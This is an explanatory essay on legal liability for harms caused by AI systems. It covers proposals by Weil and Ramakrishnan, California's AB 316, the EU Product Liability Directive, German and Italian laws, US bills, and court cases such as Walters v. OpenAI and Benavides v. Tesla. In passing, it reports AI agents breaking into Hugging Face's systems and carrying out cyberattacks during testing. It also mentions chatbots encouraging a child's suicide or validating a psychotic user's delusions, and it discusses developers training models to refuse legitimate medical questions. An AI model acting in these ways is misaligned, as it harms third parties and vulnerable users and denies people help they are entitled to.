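### Weil's proposal

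The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making judgment-proof developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, while they still have money. He favours strict liability for the most advanced AI, together with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. American courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also award them when a system causes a smaller harm but risked causing one too large for anyone to pay for or insure.

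The $10 billion example shows how this could work. Suppose the same fault also causes small accidents, which happen ten times as often as the catastrophe, and the control prevents the same proportion of them, cutting their chance from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The developer cannot pay $8 billion of the catastrophe's cost, so a court charges it a tenth of that, $800 million, for each small accident. The control now saves the developer $120 million in punitive damages as well as the original $30 million. The total of $150 million equals the expected harm the control prevents, so the developer buys it.

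The scheme works only if small accidents are much more likely than the catastrophe. If they were only twice as likely, the charge would have to be $4 billion, which the developer doesn't have. The scheme would not cover a catastrophe that has no smaller version. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and a developer facing an $800 million bill for a minor accident would have a strong incentive to hide it.

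Weil's argument against negligence concerns the kind of unexpected behavior that interested Matthias. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil says that courts applying negligence look for a precaution the company should have taken. If a model does something that current science could neither predict nor prevent, there was no such precaution, and the victim loses the case.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. Courts have held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer, when sued over its model's dangerous behaviour, pleaded that nobody could have prevented it. The developers said they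 had taken reasonable precautions.

This answer works better for a product that plainly should not exist than for a useful product whose remaining risk is slightly too high. Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shop, even if the extra danger to pedestrians outweighed the benefit of the view. Many decisions to release an AI model may be closer to the truck driver's than to the drug company's, and strict liability has the advantage for those decisions.

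### Benefits to outsiders

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. The product in the earlier example earns $1.2 million and costs $1.5 million in care and remaining harm. If it also brought $0.5 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for it, society would gain from its release, but strict liability would keep it off the market.

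Ramakrishnan expects liability rules to affect which questions a model answers. For example, a few users might harm themselves using a model's answer about the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay in every such case, it might train the model to refuse the question, even though most people who ask it have good reasons. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan also thinks hardly any court would make a developer pay because a thief learned to code from its unusually good AI tutor.

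Shavell and Weil have replied that governments should keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. A subsidy of $0.5 million would bring the product in the example back to market. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the model's answer about medicine, because the developer could take the money and still have its model refuse. The subsidy would have to depend on particular answers, and he doubts that any legislature could design such a scheme.

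Ramakrishnan seems right about that, but a negligence rule is also a strange subsidy. A careful developer doesn't have to pay for the harm that remains, which is $0.5 million in the example, whether the product benefits outsiders a great deal or not at all. If two developers are equally careful, the one with the more dangerous product gets the larger subsidy. Courts could correct this by weighing benefits against risks case by case, as Ramakrishnan wants, but they would then need the kind of knowledge he doubts a subsidy office would have.

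A compromise would limit strict liability to unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan answers that the boundary is hard to draw. An AI model that can attack a power grid would fall under strict liability, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software could help either an attacker or the engineers who fix those flaws.

### The price of knowing

The accident model assumes that a company knows p(x). A developer often doesn't, and has to decide how hard to try to find out. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage a developer from investigating, because its own test results may help a victim prove what caused the harm. The results may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages.

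In the earlier example, a developer that pays for 40 per cent of the harm expects to pay $0.8 million without the control. If investigating the risk left documents that raised its share to 80 per cent, the control would be worth buying, but the developer would spend $1 million on it and expect to pay another $0.4 million for the remaining accidents. Investigating would therefore leave the developer $0.6 million worse off, even though it would make society safer.

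A defender of strict liability can argue that a company has more reason to look for unexpected harms in advance if it must pay for them. Shavell similarly criticizes rules that excuse freak accidents, saying they reduce the incentive to become informed. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem and might make it worse. If a developer publishes its model's weights and somebody uses a copy in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was used, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs. Publishing may therefore be both riskier and harder to trace. Under negligence, the developer at least has to fear that a court will find the riskier choice unreasonable.

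Both sides have a point, and the balance probably depends on how likely victims are to win without the company's documents. If they usually would, ignorance offers little protection and the company might as well look. If they rarely would, it has a strong financial reason not to. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough, and that governments or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating the risks. (He would also adjust negligence itself, for instance by letting juries infer carelessness from a plain malfunction.)

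### Whether reputation can replace liability

Customers can punish a developer for a dangerous product without going to court, by paying less for it. Shavell models this with the "full price", which is the market price plus the accident losses a customer expects to bear. Suppose the $100 million accident would fall on the developer's one million customers. The control costs $1 per customer and cuts each customer's expected harm from $2 to 50 cents. Customers who understand the difference in risk will pay up to $1.50 more for the safer product, so the developer buys the control even if nobody can sue.

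That result depends on customers knowing the risk of each company's product. If they know only the industry's average risk, a developer that buys the control can't charge more for its product, so without liability no developer will buy it. If customers also underestimate the average, they buy too much of the product. Strict liability then has an advantage over negligence, because it puts the full expected harm into the price. AI customers seem more likely to know only the average risk, or to underestimate it, than to know each product's risk, since even the developer may struggle to say how often its agent will misbehave in a particular office.

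In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued that for many widely sold products, the costs of product liability may well exceed its benefits. Makers of such products already fear losing sales and must satisfy regulators, and many injured people have insurance that pays them anyway. Lawsuits are also expensive. In a 2005 survey, Shavell cited estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

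John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought Polinsky and Shavell trusted markets and regulators too much and had too little evidence that lawsuits add nothing to safety. They also objected to judging the law only by its effect on accidents, because the law also gives an injured person the right to hold the wrongdoer to account, whereas falling sales may punish the company but don't give that person anything.

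Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI, on its own terms. It relies on regulation, which AI developers mostly do not yet face in the way that carmakers do. It also relies on customers learning about failures, and they sometimes learn about them because somebody sued. Ramakrishnan describes a theory that negligence suits are especially useful for informing customers, since a victim who must prove carelessness has to uncover the company's internal decisions. He is not convinced that this justifies placing the burden of proving carelessness on victims. He expects victims to look for evidence of bad conduct even without that burden, because it can increase what they win.

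The argument fails more completely when the victims aren't customers. If the $100 million accident falls on strangers, the customers' expected harm is zero with or without the control, and they have no selfish reason to pay an extra dollar for it. Hugging Face had not chosen the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems, and could not have avoided them by shopping elsewhere. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that markets discipline companies much less for this kind of accident than for harm to their own customers. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

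Customers may still leave a company that has hurt strangers, out of conscience or fear of being next, and employees and politicians may also turn against it. Whether these reactions are large enough has to be measured. Trout describes another weakness. An AI accident as notorious as Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, and a developer that considers only its own share of that damage will spend too little on prevention.

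### Several companies and their rivals

Splitting liability among the companies behind an AI product can weaken each company's incentive to take care. Shavell considers two injurers whose care jointly determines the probability of an accident, p(x₁, x₂). Suppose a court applying strict liability splits the $100 million equally between a developer and a deployer. The $1 million control now saves the developer only $0.75 million in expected liability, so the developer skips it. To preserve both companies' incentives under strict liability, each would have to face the entire $100 million, but the usual rule is that their payments add up to the harm.

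A negligence rule avoids this problem if the court sets the standards of care correctly. When the deployer has taken due care, a careless developer bears the whole loss, so it has a strong incentive to buy the control. The same is true of a careless deployer when the developer has taken due care.

The two companies could also solve the problem by contract. The developer's control saves the deployer $0.75 million too, so both gain if they share its price. Shavell finds that injurers who act together take the right amount of care because they bear the whole cost between them. For AI, the deployer must know that the control exists and check that the developer has installed it. A powerful developer may instead use the contract to pass its liability to a small deployer that could never pay. For a similar problem, Shavell proposes making a large contractor liable for a small subcontractor's accidents,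 since the larger firm can supervise the smaller one.

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which making a developer pay for a deployer's carelessness could do harm. A university takes a copy of the developer's model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If the developer had to pay, it might stop supplying universities. The case for making the developer pay is stronger when it can still monitor or limit what the deployer does.

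Sometimes nobody can tell which company's model caused the harm. Courts traditionally make a defendant pay only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If three developers' models are equally likely to have written a piece of malware, each has only a one-in-three chance of being the source, so none of the developers pays. Shavell describes an alternative in which each company pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In theory, this restores the right incentive to take care, if courts can calculate the probabilities.

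Competition can lead a developer to skip a worthwhile control even if victims are always compensated in full. Suppose that testing the $1 million control delays a product by a month, and that the delay gives a rival a 5 per cent chance of taking a market worth $100 million in profit. The delay costs the developer $5 million on average, which raises the control's total cost to $6 million. The developer will skip the control because it would save only $1.5 million in compensation. Most of the $5 million isn't a loss to society, since the rival would earn the profit instead.

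In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a formal model of a more extreme race, where the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything and each team can go faster by neglecting safety. They found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can letting teams know how advanced their rivals are. The result depends on the winner taking everything, whereas today's developers share a market. But Trout also sees a race for market share as one of the forces distorting their spending on safety. He adds that safety research is expensive to start and that rivals can use the results, so each developer has a reason to wait for others to do it.

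For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems tied for the highest average severity. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These are opinions, and several of the risks overlap, so the figure is best read as a measure of concern.

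In the example, a rule that made every rival run the same month of tests would remove the $5 million penalty and bring the cost of the control back to $1 million, because no company would get a month ahead of the others.

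## What statutes and legal doctrine say

Ramakrishnan argues that tort law will have to govern most of the risks of AI development until governments regulate it in more detail. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as carelessness and fraud, gives an injured person several ways to claim compensation from a company. A company's inability to predict what its AI system will do weakens some of these claims and strengthens others.

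### Negligence

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The claimant has to prove that:

1. the company owed her a duty to take care;
2. it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken;
3. this failure caused her harm, and the harm was not too remote from the risk that made the conduct careless;
4. the harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

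What the company could have foreseen matters at the first three steps, so a developer whose model does something unprecedented has several chances to defeat the claim. The developer will describe the event narrowly, and the claimant broadly. As with blame, the useful description is one that would have pointed to a precaution.

Unpredictability can also help the claimant. If a company knew that its agent might behave unexpectedly and still neglected to monitor it or keep a way to stop it, the claimant can point to that omission without explaining why the model misbehaved.

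### Product liability

In a product liability case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant supplied a product commercially, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, such as a bottle with a crack, and the maker is liable however careful it was. For a design defect, many courts require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, while some consider whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. The third kind of defect is a lack of adequate warnings.

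The rule on manufacturing defects would help the victims of an unpredictable model most, because it applies however careful the maker was. But Ramakrishnan thinks it probably does not fit models with egregious flaws. A manufacturing defect affects only some units, such as one cracked bottle in a batch, whereas every customer of an AI model uses the same weights. The flaw looks more like a design defect, so the claimant has to argue about what the developer should have foreseen and done differently. The consumer-expectations test is easier to meet, because people expect a chatbot not to encourage a child to kill himself, whether or not any engineer can explain why it did.

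Product liability applies to an AI model only if the model counts as a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no American state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts treat AI models as products, he expects product liability not to cover many cases without a commercial sale, such as those involving models that developers use internally, stolen models, and many models whose weights developers give away.

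### Vicarious liability and dangerous activities

A claimant who sues an employer under vicarious liability has to prove that the worker was an employee, committed a tort, and was doing the job at the time. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer has to pay even if it trained him well and he had never had an accident. A similar rule for AI agents would make their unpredictability almost irrelevant, because an employer is liable even for torts it didn't expect.

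Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to AI agents because it requires the worker to have committed a tort, and an AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty. Some scholars have proposed that courts treat an agent's actions as torts anyway. A court would then need a standard for deciding when an agent was careless. If it compared the agent with a careful person, an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people overall could still fail because it makes a few that no person would. If it compared the agent with other AI agents, any behavior common across the industry would count as careful. Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual and normative difficulties in the proposal.

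The remaining route is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many judges follow, requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. The claimant must also prove that the activity caused the harm.

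A developer that says no amount of care could have prevented an accident helps the claimant prove the first condition, that the activity is dangerous even when done with reasonable care. The second condition, that the activity is uncommon, becomes harder to meet as more people use AI, though Shavell has criticised courts for requiring it at all. Much would depend on whether a judge describes the activity as offering a chatbot, which is common, or as training models that can break into other companies' servers, which few companies do.

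### Two gaps in negligence law

Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent, and the agent defrauds a customer. If a human salesman had done this, his employer would have had to pay for the fraud. But the AI cannot commit fraud and its developer never intended any, so the customer has to sue for negligence. Courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damaged property, only in narrow circumstances, so she recovers nothing. A child can also be left without compensation if a careless developer's chatbot holds sexualised conversations with them and causes severe emotional distress. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole" problem.

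(Moffatt's claim against Air Canada fell under one of the exceptions, because courts do hold companies liable for careless false statements on which a customer reasonably relies.)

Courts limit claims for lost money partly because a single mistake can make an enormous number of people lose money. That worry applies strongly to a model with millions of users, and Ramakrishnan would require developers only to take care not to release agents that do things that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did them. A court could also base the duty on clear expectations of safety that consumers or third parties hold. In either case, the claimant would still have to prove carelessness. The first version would help the defrauded customer more than the woman whose booking agent cancelled her hotel room. A travel clerk who made the same mistake would not commit an intentional tort or a crime,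 so she would have to rely on her contract.

The other gap concerns proof of carelessness, or breach. A chatbot might assure a plainly psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he might then kill her. Ramakrishnan expects that the victim's family could usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But finding that evidence costs money and the outcome is uncertain, so the family may accept a small settlement or never sue.

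His remedy is a "behavioural malfunction doctrine". In its weaker form, a claimant who proves that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way can take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury may decide in her favour. In the stronger form, the developer must then prove that it was careful.

Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some ordinary accidents, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury may conclude that somebody inside was careless, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone is. This reasoning is weaker for language models. A model with hundreds of millions of users may do something appalling to a few of them even if its developer took every reasonable precaution. The better argument for the rule is that the developer holds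 the evidence. Under the stronger form of the rule, a careful developer can produce its test records, and a developer that has none will probably lose.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behaviour that would be a tort or crime if a person did it, behaviour that violates clear expectations in society, or behaviour that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions. The last definition is easy to apply when a developer has published rules for its model, but it gives developers a reason to publish vaguer rules. Ramakrishnan anticipates this by including intentions that a developer would be negligent not to have.

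### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The legislature passed it as Assembly Bill 316. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the Assembly's final vote was 78 to 0 and the bill became law on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

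The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, acknowledges that no defendant had yet succeeded with this defence and cites Air Canada's failed attempt as an example. The bill's supporters did not want to wait decades for litigation to settle the question. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood that aim but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In September 2025 the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

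Under the Californian statute, a developer may no longer tell a jury that its AI agent acted on its own. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise any other defence, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does little to change the dispute about unpredictability, because a developer may still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did, and much of the evidence would be the same as for the prohibited argument. The statute matters more for causation. When a person freely chooses to do harm, courts sometimes treat that choice as breaking the chain between an earlier careless act and the injury. A Californian defendant should not be able to argue that its AI agent broke the chain in this way.

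The law also applies to companies that merely use AI, including those that cannot see how the developer trained it. These companies can try to shift some of the blame to the developer.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further by making software companies liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

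The new Directive's definition of a product includes software. Under the recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the articles, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. These recitals appear in an earlier print of the same law, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). But information is not a product. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, the company may argue that only the information was bad, and the user will reply that the software producing it was defective. The text does not clearly settle which argument is right.

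A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Under the European Union's recitals, a company that builds a product capable of unexpected behaviour should still have to pay for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer of Matthias's lifts therefore couldn't avoid liability by saying that the lifts had taught themselves. The executive stranded on the 34th floor would get no compensation, however, because he lost only time and money. A company also can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, so a notice under the chat window that the AI may make mistakes is unlikely to protect it.

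### Control after release

Manufacturers can ordinarily defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The European Union has removed this defence for defects in software that remains within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises a component, update or modification, or is merely able to supply software updates. Most developers who run a model on their own servers will meet this test for as long as they offer the model. They are also liable for harm caused by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

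The definition is harder to apply to open-weight models. A developer that publishes a safer version cannot make anyone install it. The recitals exclude liability for a missing update when its installation is beyond the manufacturer's control. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers to its other services could have trouble claiming that exemption.

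Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. This could apply to a company that retrains a general language model to give medical advice. If a defective model is a component of another company's app, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the app's maker or the model's developer, and leave them to divide the cost. That removes much of the "many hands" problem for the victim. None of these companies can avoid liability through a contract term, so the software industry's "as is" clause has no effect on these claims.

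### Disclosure and proof

The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Once she presents a plausible claim, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the company to compile new documents from existing information and to present technical material in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets.

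The European Union requires courts to presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. This is close to the stronger form of Ramakrishnan's proposal, except that a court presumes a defect rather than carelessness, so a company can't rebut the presumption just by proving that it was careful.

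Courts must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are at least likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the causal link hard to prove. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rules are less useful against a developer that never looked for a danger, because it may have to organise the records it has, but the Directive doesn't require it to run the tests it skipped. However, if another law requires a product to keep logs and the product doesn't, the court presumes a defect.

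### Defects that nobody could have found

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't rely on the defence just because its own engineers knew less than others in the field.

This defence is hard to apply to unpredictable AI. A developer could argue that no known method would have found one dangerous answer among countless possible conversations. The claimant could reply that asking the right question would have revealed it in a minute. She could also describe the defect more broadly, as a lack of safeguards in a system everybody knew was unreliable. Courts have not yet chosen between these arguments.

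The defence also depends on when the defect could have been discovered. The article refers to knowledge at the time of release or during the manufacturer's control, while the matching recital mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a developer that can still update its system will have to show that the defect was undiscoverable throughout that period. If the voice assistant's tone unexpectedly restarted a hospital pump, its developer would have a good chance of using the defence against the first injured patient, but a much smaller chance against a patient injured by the same fault after hospitals had reported it.

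The European Union also lets member countries remove the defence. They may keep existing laws that do so, and introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Two patients with the same injury could therefore get different legal results in different countries.

### What the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive, though an insurer that has compensated someone can take over that person's claim. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, and the financial losses that follow. The Directive's recitals exclude purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination when these occur on their own. Moffatt therefore could not have used the Directive to recover his fare, and a job applicant could not use it if an employer's system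 rejected her because of her race. Other national laws may still help them.

Claims can't cover property used exclusively for work, or data used even partly for work. If an AI agent damages a laptop that a translator uses both at home and for her job, she can claim for the laptop, but not for any work files the agent deletes.

Lost money may be the most common harm from AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details must bear any losses that result. Those customers could not use the Directive to recover the money from the agent's maker. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI either, because Hugging Face is a company.

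The Directive is broader in one respect than the American product liability law that Ramakrishnan describes. It treats a company that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer, and the company's first commercial use of the software within the EU can count as putting it into service. A person injured by a system that the developer never sold may therefore have a claim.

### How Germany and Italy are applying and extending the rules

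EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October 2026, and the Act takes effect on 9 December, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

Court-ordered disclosure is new to German product liability law, and the German parliament extended it to third parties such as suppliers and regulators. So if a patient sues the maker of a healthcare app, the court can order the developer of the underlying model to provide documents. But third parties may refuse to reveal their trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if they fail to disclose, so a claimant who mainly needs the developer's training records would do better to sue the developer as well. A German court can also appoint an independent expert to assess whether material such as source code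 or training data needs to stay confidential. At first, only the other side's lawyers may see the material.

Italy's Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, creates no new strict liability but makes other civil claims over harm from AI easier to prove, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary. A court can order disclosure of system logs, risk-management documents and information about human oversight. If a defendant withholds documents that the EU's AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the AI Act was breached, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise. A claimant can also sue the defendant's liability insurer directly.

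For now, the presumption about the AI Act will probably help fewer people than it first appears, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that resembled Italy's decree. It would have given people suing for negligence access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume some causal links. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

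The dispute has since revived, partly because AI agents carried out cyberattacks during tests. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, socialist and Green members called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes, and asked for a law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the Act sufficient. The split does not entirely follow party lines, however, as Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, is among those who see gaps in the law (interview by Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

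The two sides are partly talking about different problems, preventing harm and compensating for it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the largest developers under the AI Act and fine them, which may prevent some harm. But neither a fine nor the Product Liability Directive compensates a company when someone else's agent enters its servers. That company has to rely on national negligence law, which differs from country to country. Opponents of a new directive do not address this gap when they argue that the AI Act is enough, though they could fairly answer that few such cases have occurred and that the new product liability rules should have a chance to work first.

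### Proposals in the United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom may follow the EU. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the country's strict product liability law. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish a final report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The government would then decide whether to legislate. British companies that sell software to consumers in the EU will have to comply with the EU's rules in the meantime.

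In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a federal product liability bill for AI, the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in September 2025. Under the bill, a claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Developers would be strictly liable for such a defect. In a statement from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer.

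The bill defines a design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system, so a developer could not argue that a surprising ability was not part of the design. A claimant who alleges a defective design would ordinarily still have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. It is unclear whether she could avoid this requirement by relying on the strict liability clause. A court could infer a defect from the kind of incident that a defect ordinarily causes, much as in the weaker form of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. Claims about warnings would remain difficult, because the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

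The bill could also require a deployer to pay in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. It would bar terms of service from unreasonably limiting liability.

Unlike the EU's Directive, the bill covers financial loss and emotional distress without physical injury. It is less clear whether companies can sue. The bill refers to harm to businesses and defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, but it lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue. The table compares how three kinds of claimant would probably fare.

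| Claimant | American negligence law today | EU Directive | AI LEAD Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager with a diagnosed psychological injury from a chatbot | Doubtful without physical harm | Can claim if the chatbot is defective | Can claim |
| Customer whose AI agent loses her savings | Usually cannot claim | Cannot claim | Can claim |
| Company hacked by an agent that a developer was testing | Doubtful if it lost only money | Cannot claim | Doubtful, partly because the developer had not sold or distributed the agent |

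The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this may be unfair and raise due process objections. The bill's definition of AI is also so broad that it could cover much ordinary software. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025).

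On 30 September 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

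Unpredictability would be a better defence in a criminal trial than in most civil ones, because serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or recklessness. Italy's decree partly avoids this difficulty for prosecutors by making it a crime to omit a required safeguard from a high-risk system, intentionally or through gross negligence, if the omission endangers life or safety. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company had predicted what the system would do.

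## What courts and settlements have shown

Courts have ruled in only a handful of cases about harm from AI systems. The companies in those cases have argued that a customer or a driver made the decision, that they had warned users about errors, or that the law did not cover their product. They have seldom argued that nobody could have controlled the system. Control is more central to the pending suits, because state governments accuse OpenAI of having lost it.

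### False answers

The decision against Air Canada does not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not have to decide how accurate a careful airline could have made its chatbot, because Air Canada offered no evidence on that question.

OpenAI did offer evidence when a similar question came up in Georgia. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT could not open the link but eventually produced a summary in which a radio host named Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit did not involve him. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

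Walters sued for defamation, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several separate reasons. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters had lost nothing. He had failed to prove carelessness, because OpenAI presented evidence of its work to reduce false answers and he did not show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. The judge reasoned that making OpenAI pay merely because its model can make mistakes would amount to strict liability.

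So OpenAI's admission that its model is unreliable helped its defence. Moffatt had no such warning, and he bought his tickets relying on what he read. If Riehl had believed the summary and Walters had lost his job over it, the Georgia court would have faced a much harder case.

### Who made the decision

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplies a tool and that its customers decide whom to hire.

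In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claims against the software company go ahead. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf, if the employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period covered by the claim.

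The two rulings make it harder for a vendor to escape a claim by leaving the last step to its customers, but neither decides whether the software discriminates.

Only one of these cases has produced a jury verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance software, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The Tesla ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

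Tesla blamed McGee, who had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. It said no car of that time would have prevented the crash. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and did too little to check that they were paying attention. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and 67 per cent on McGee. It valued the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

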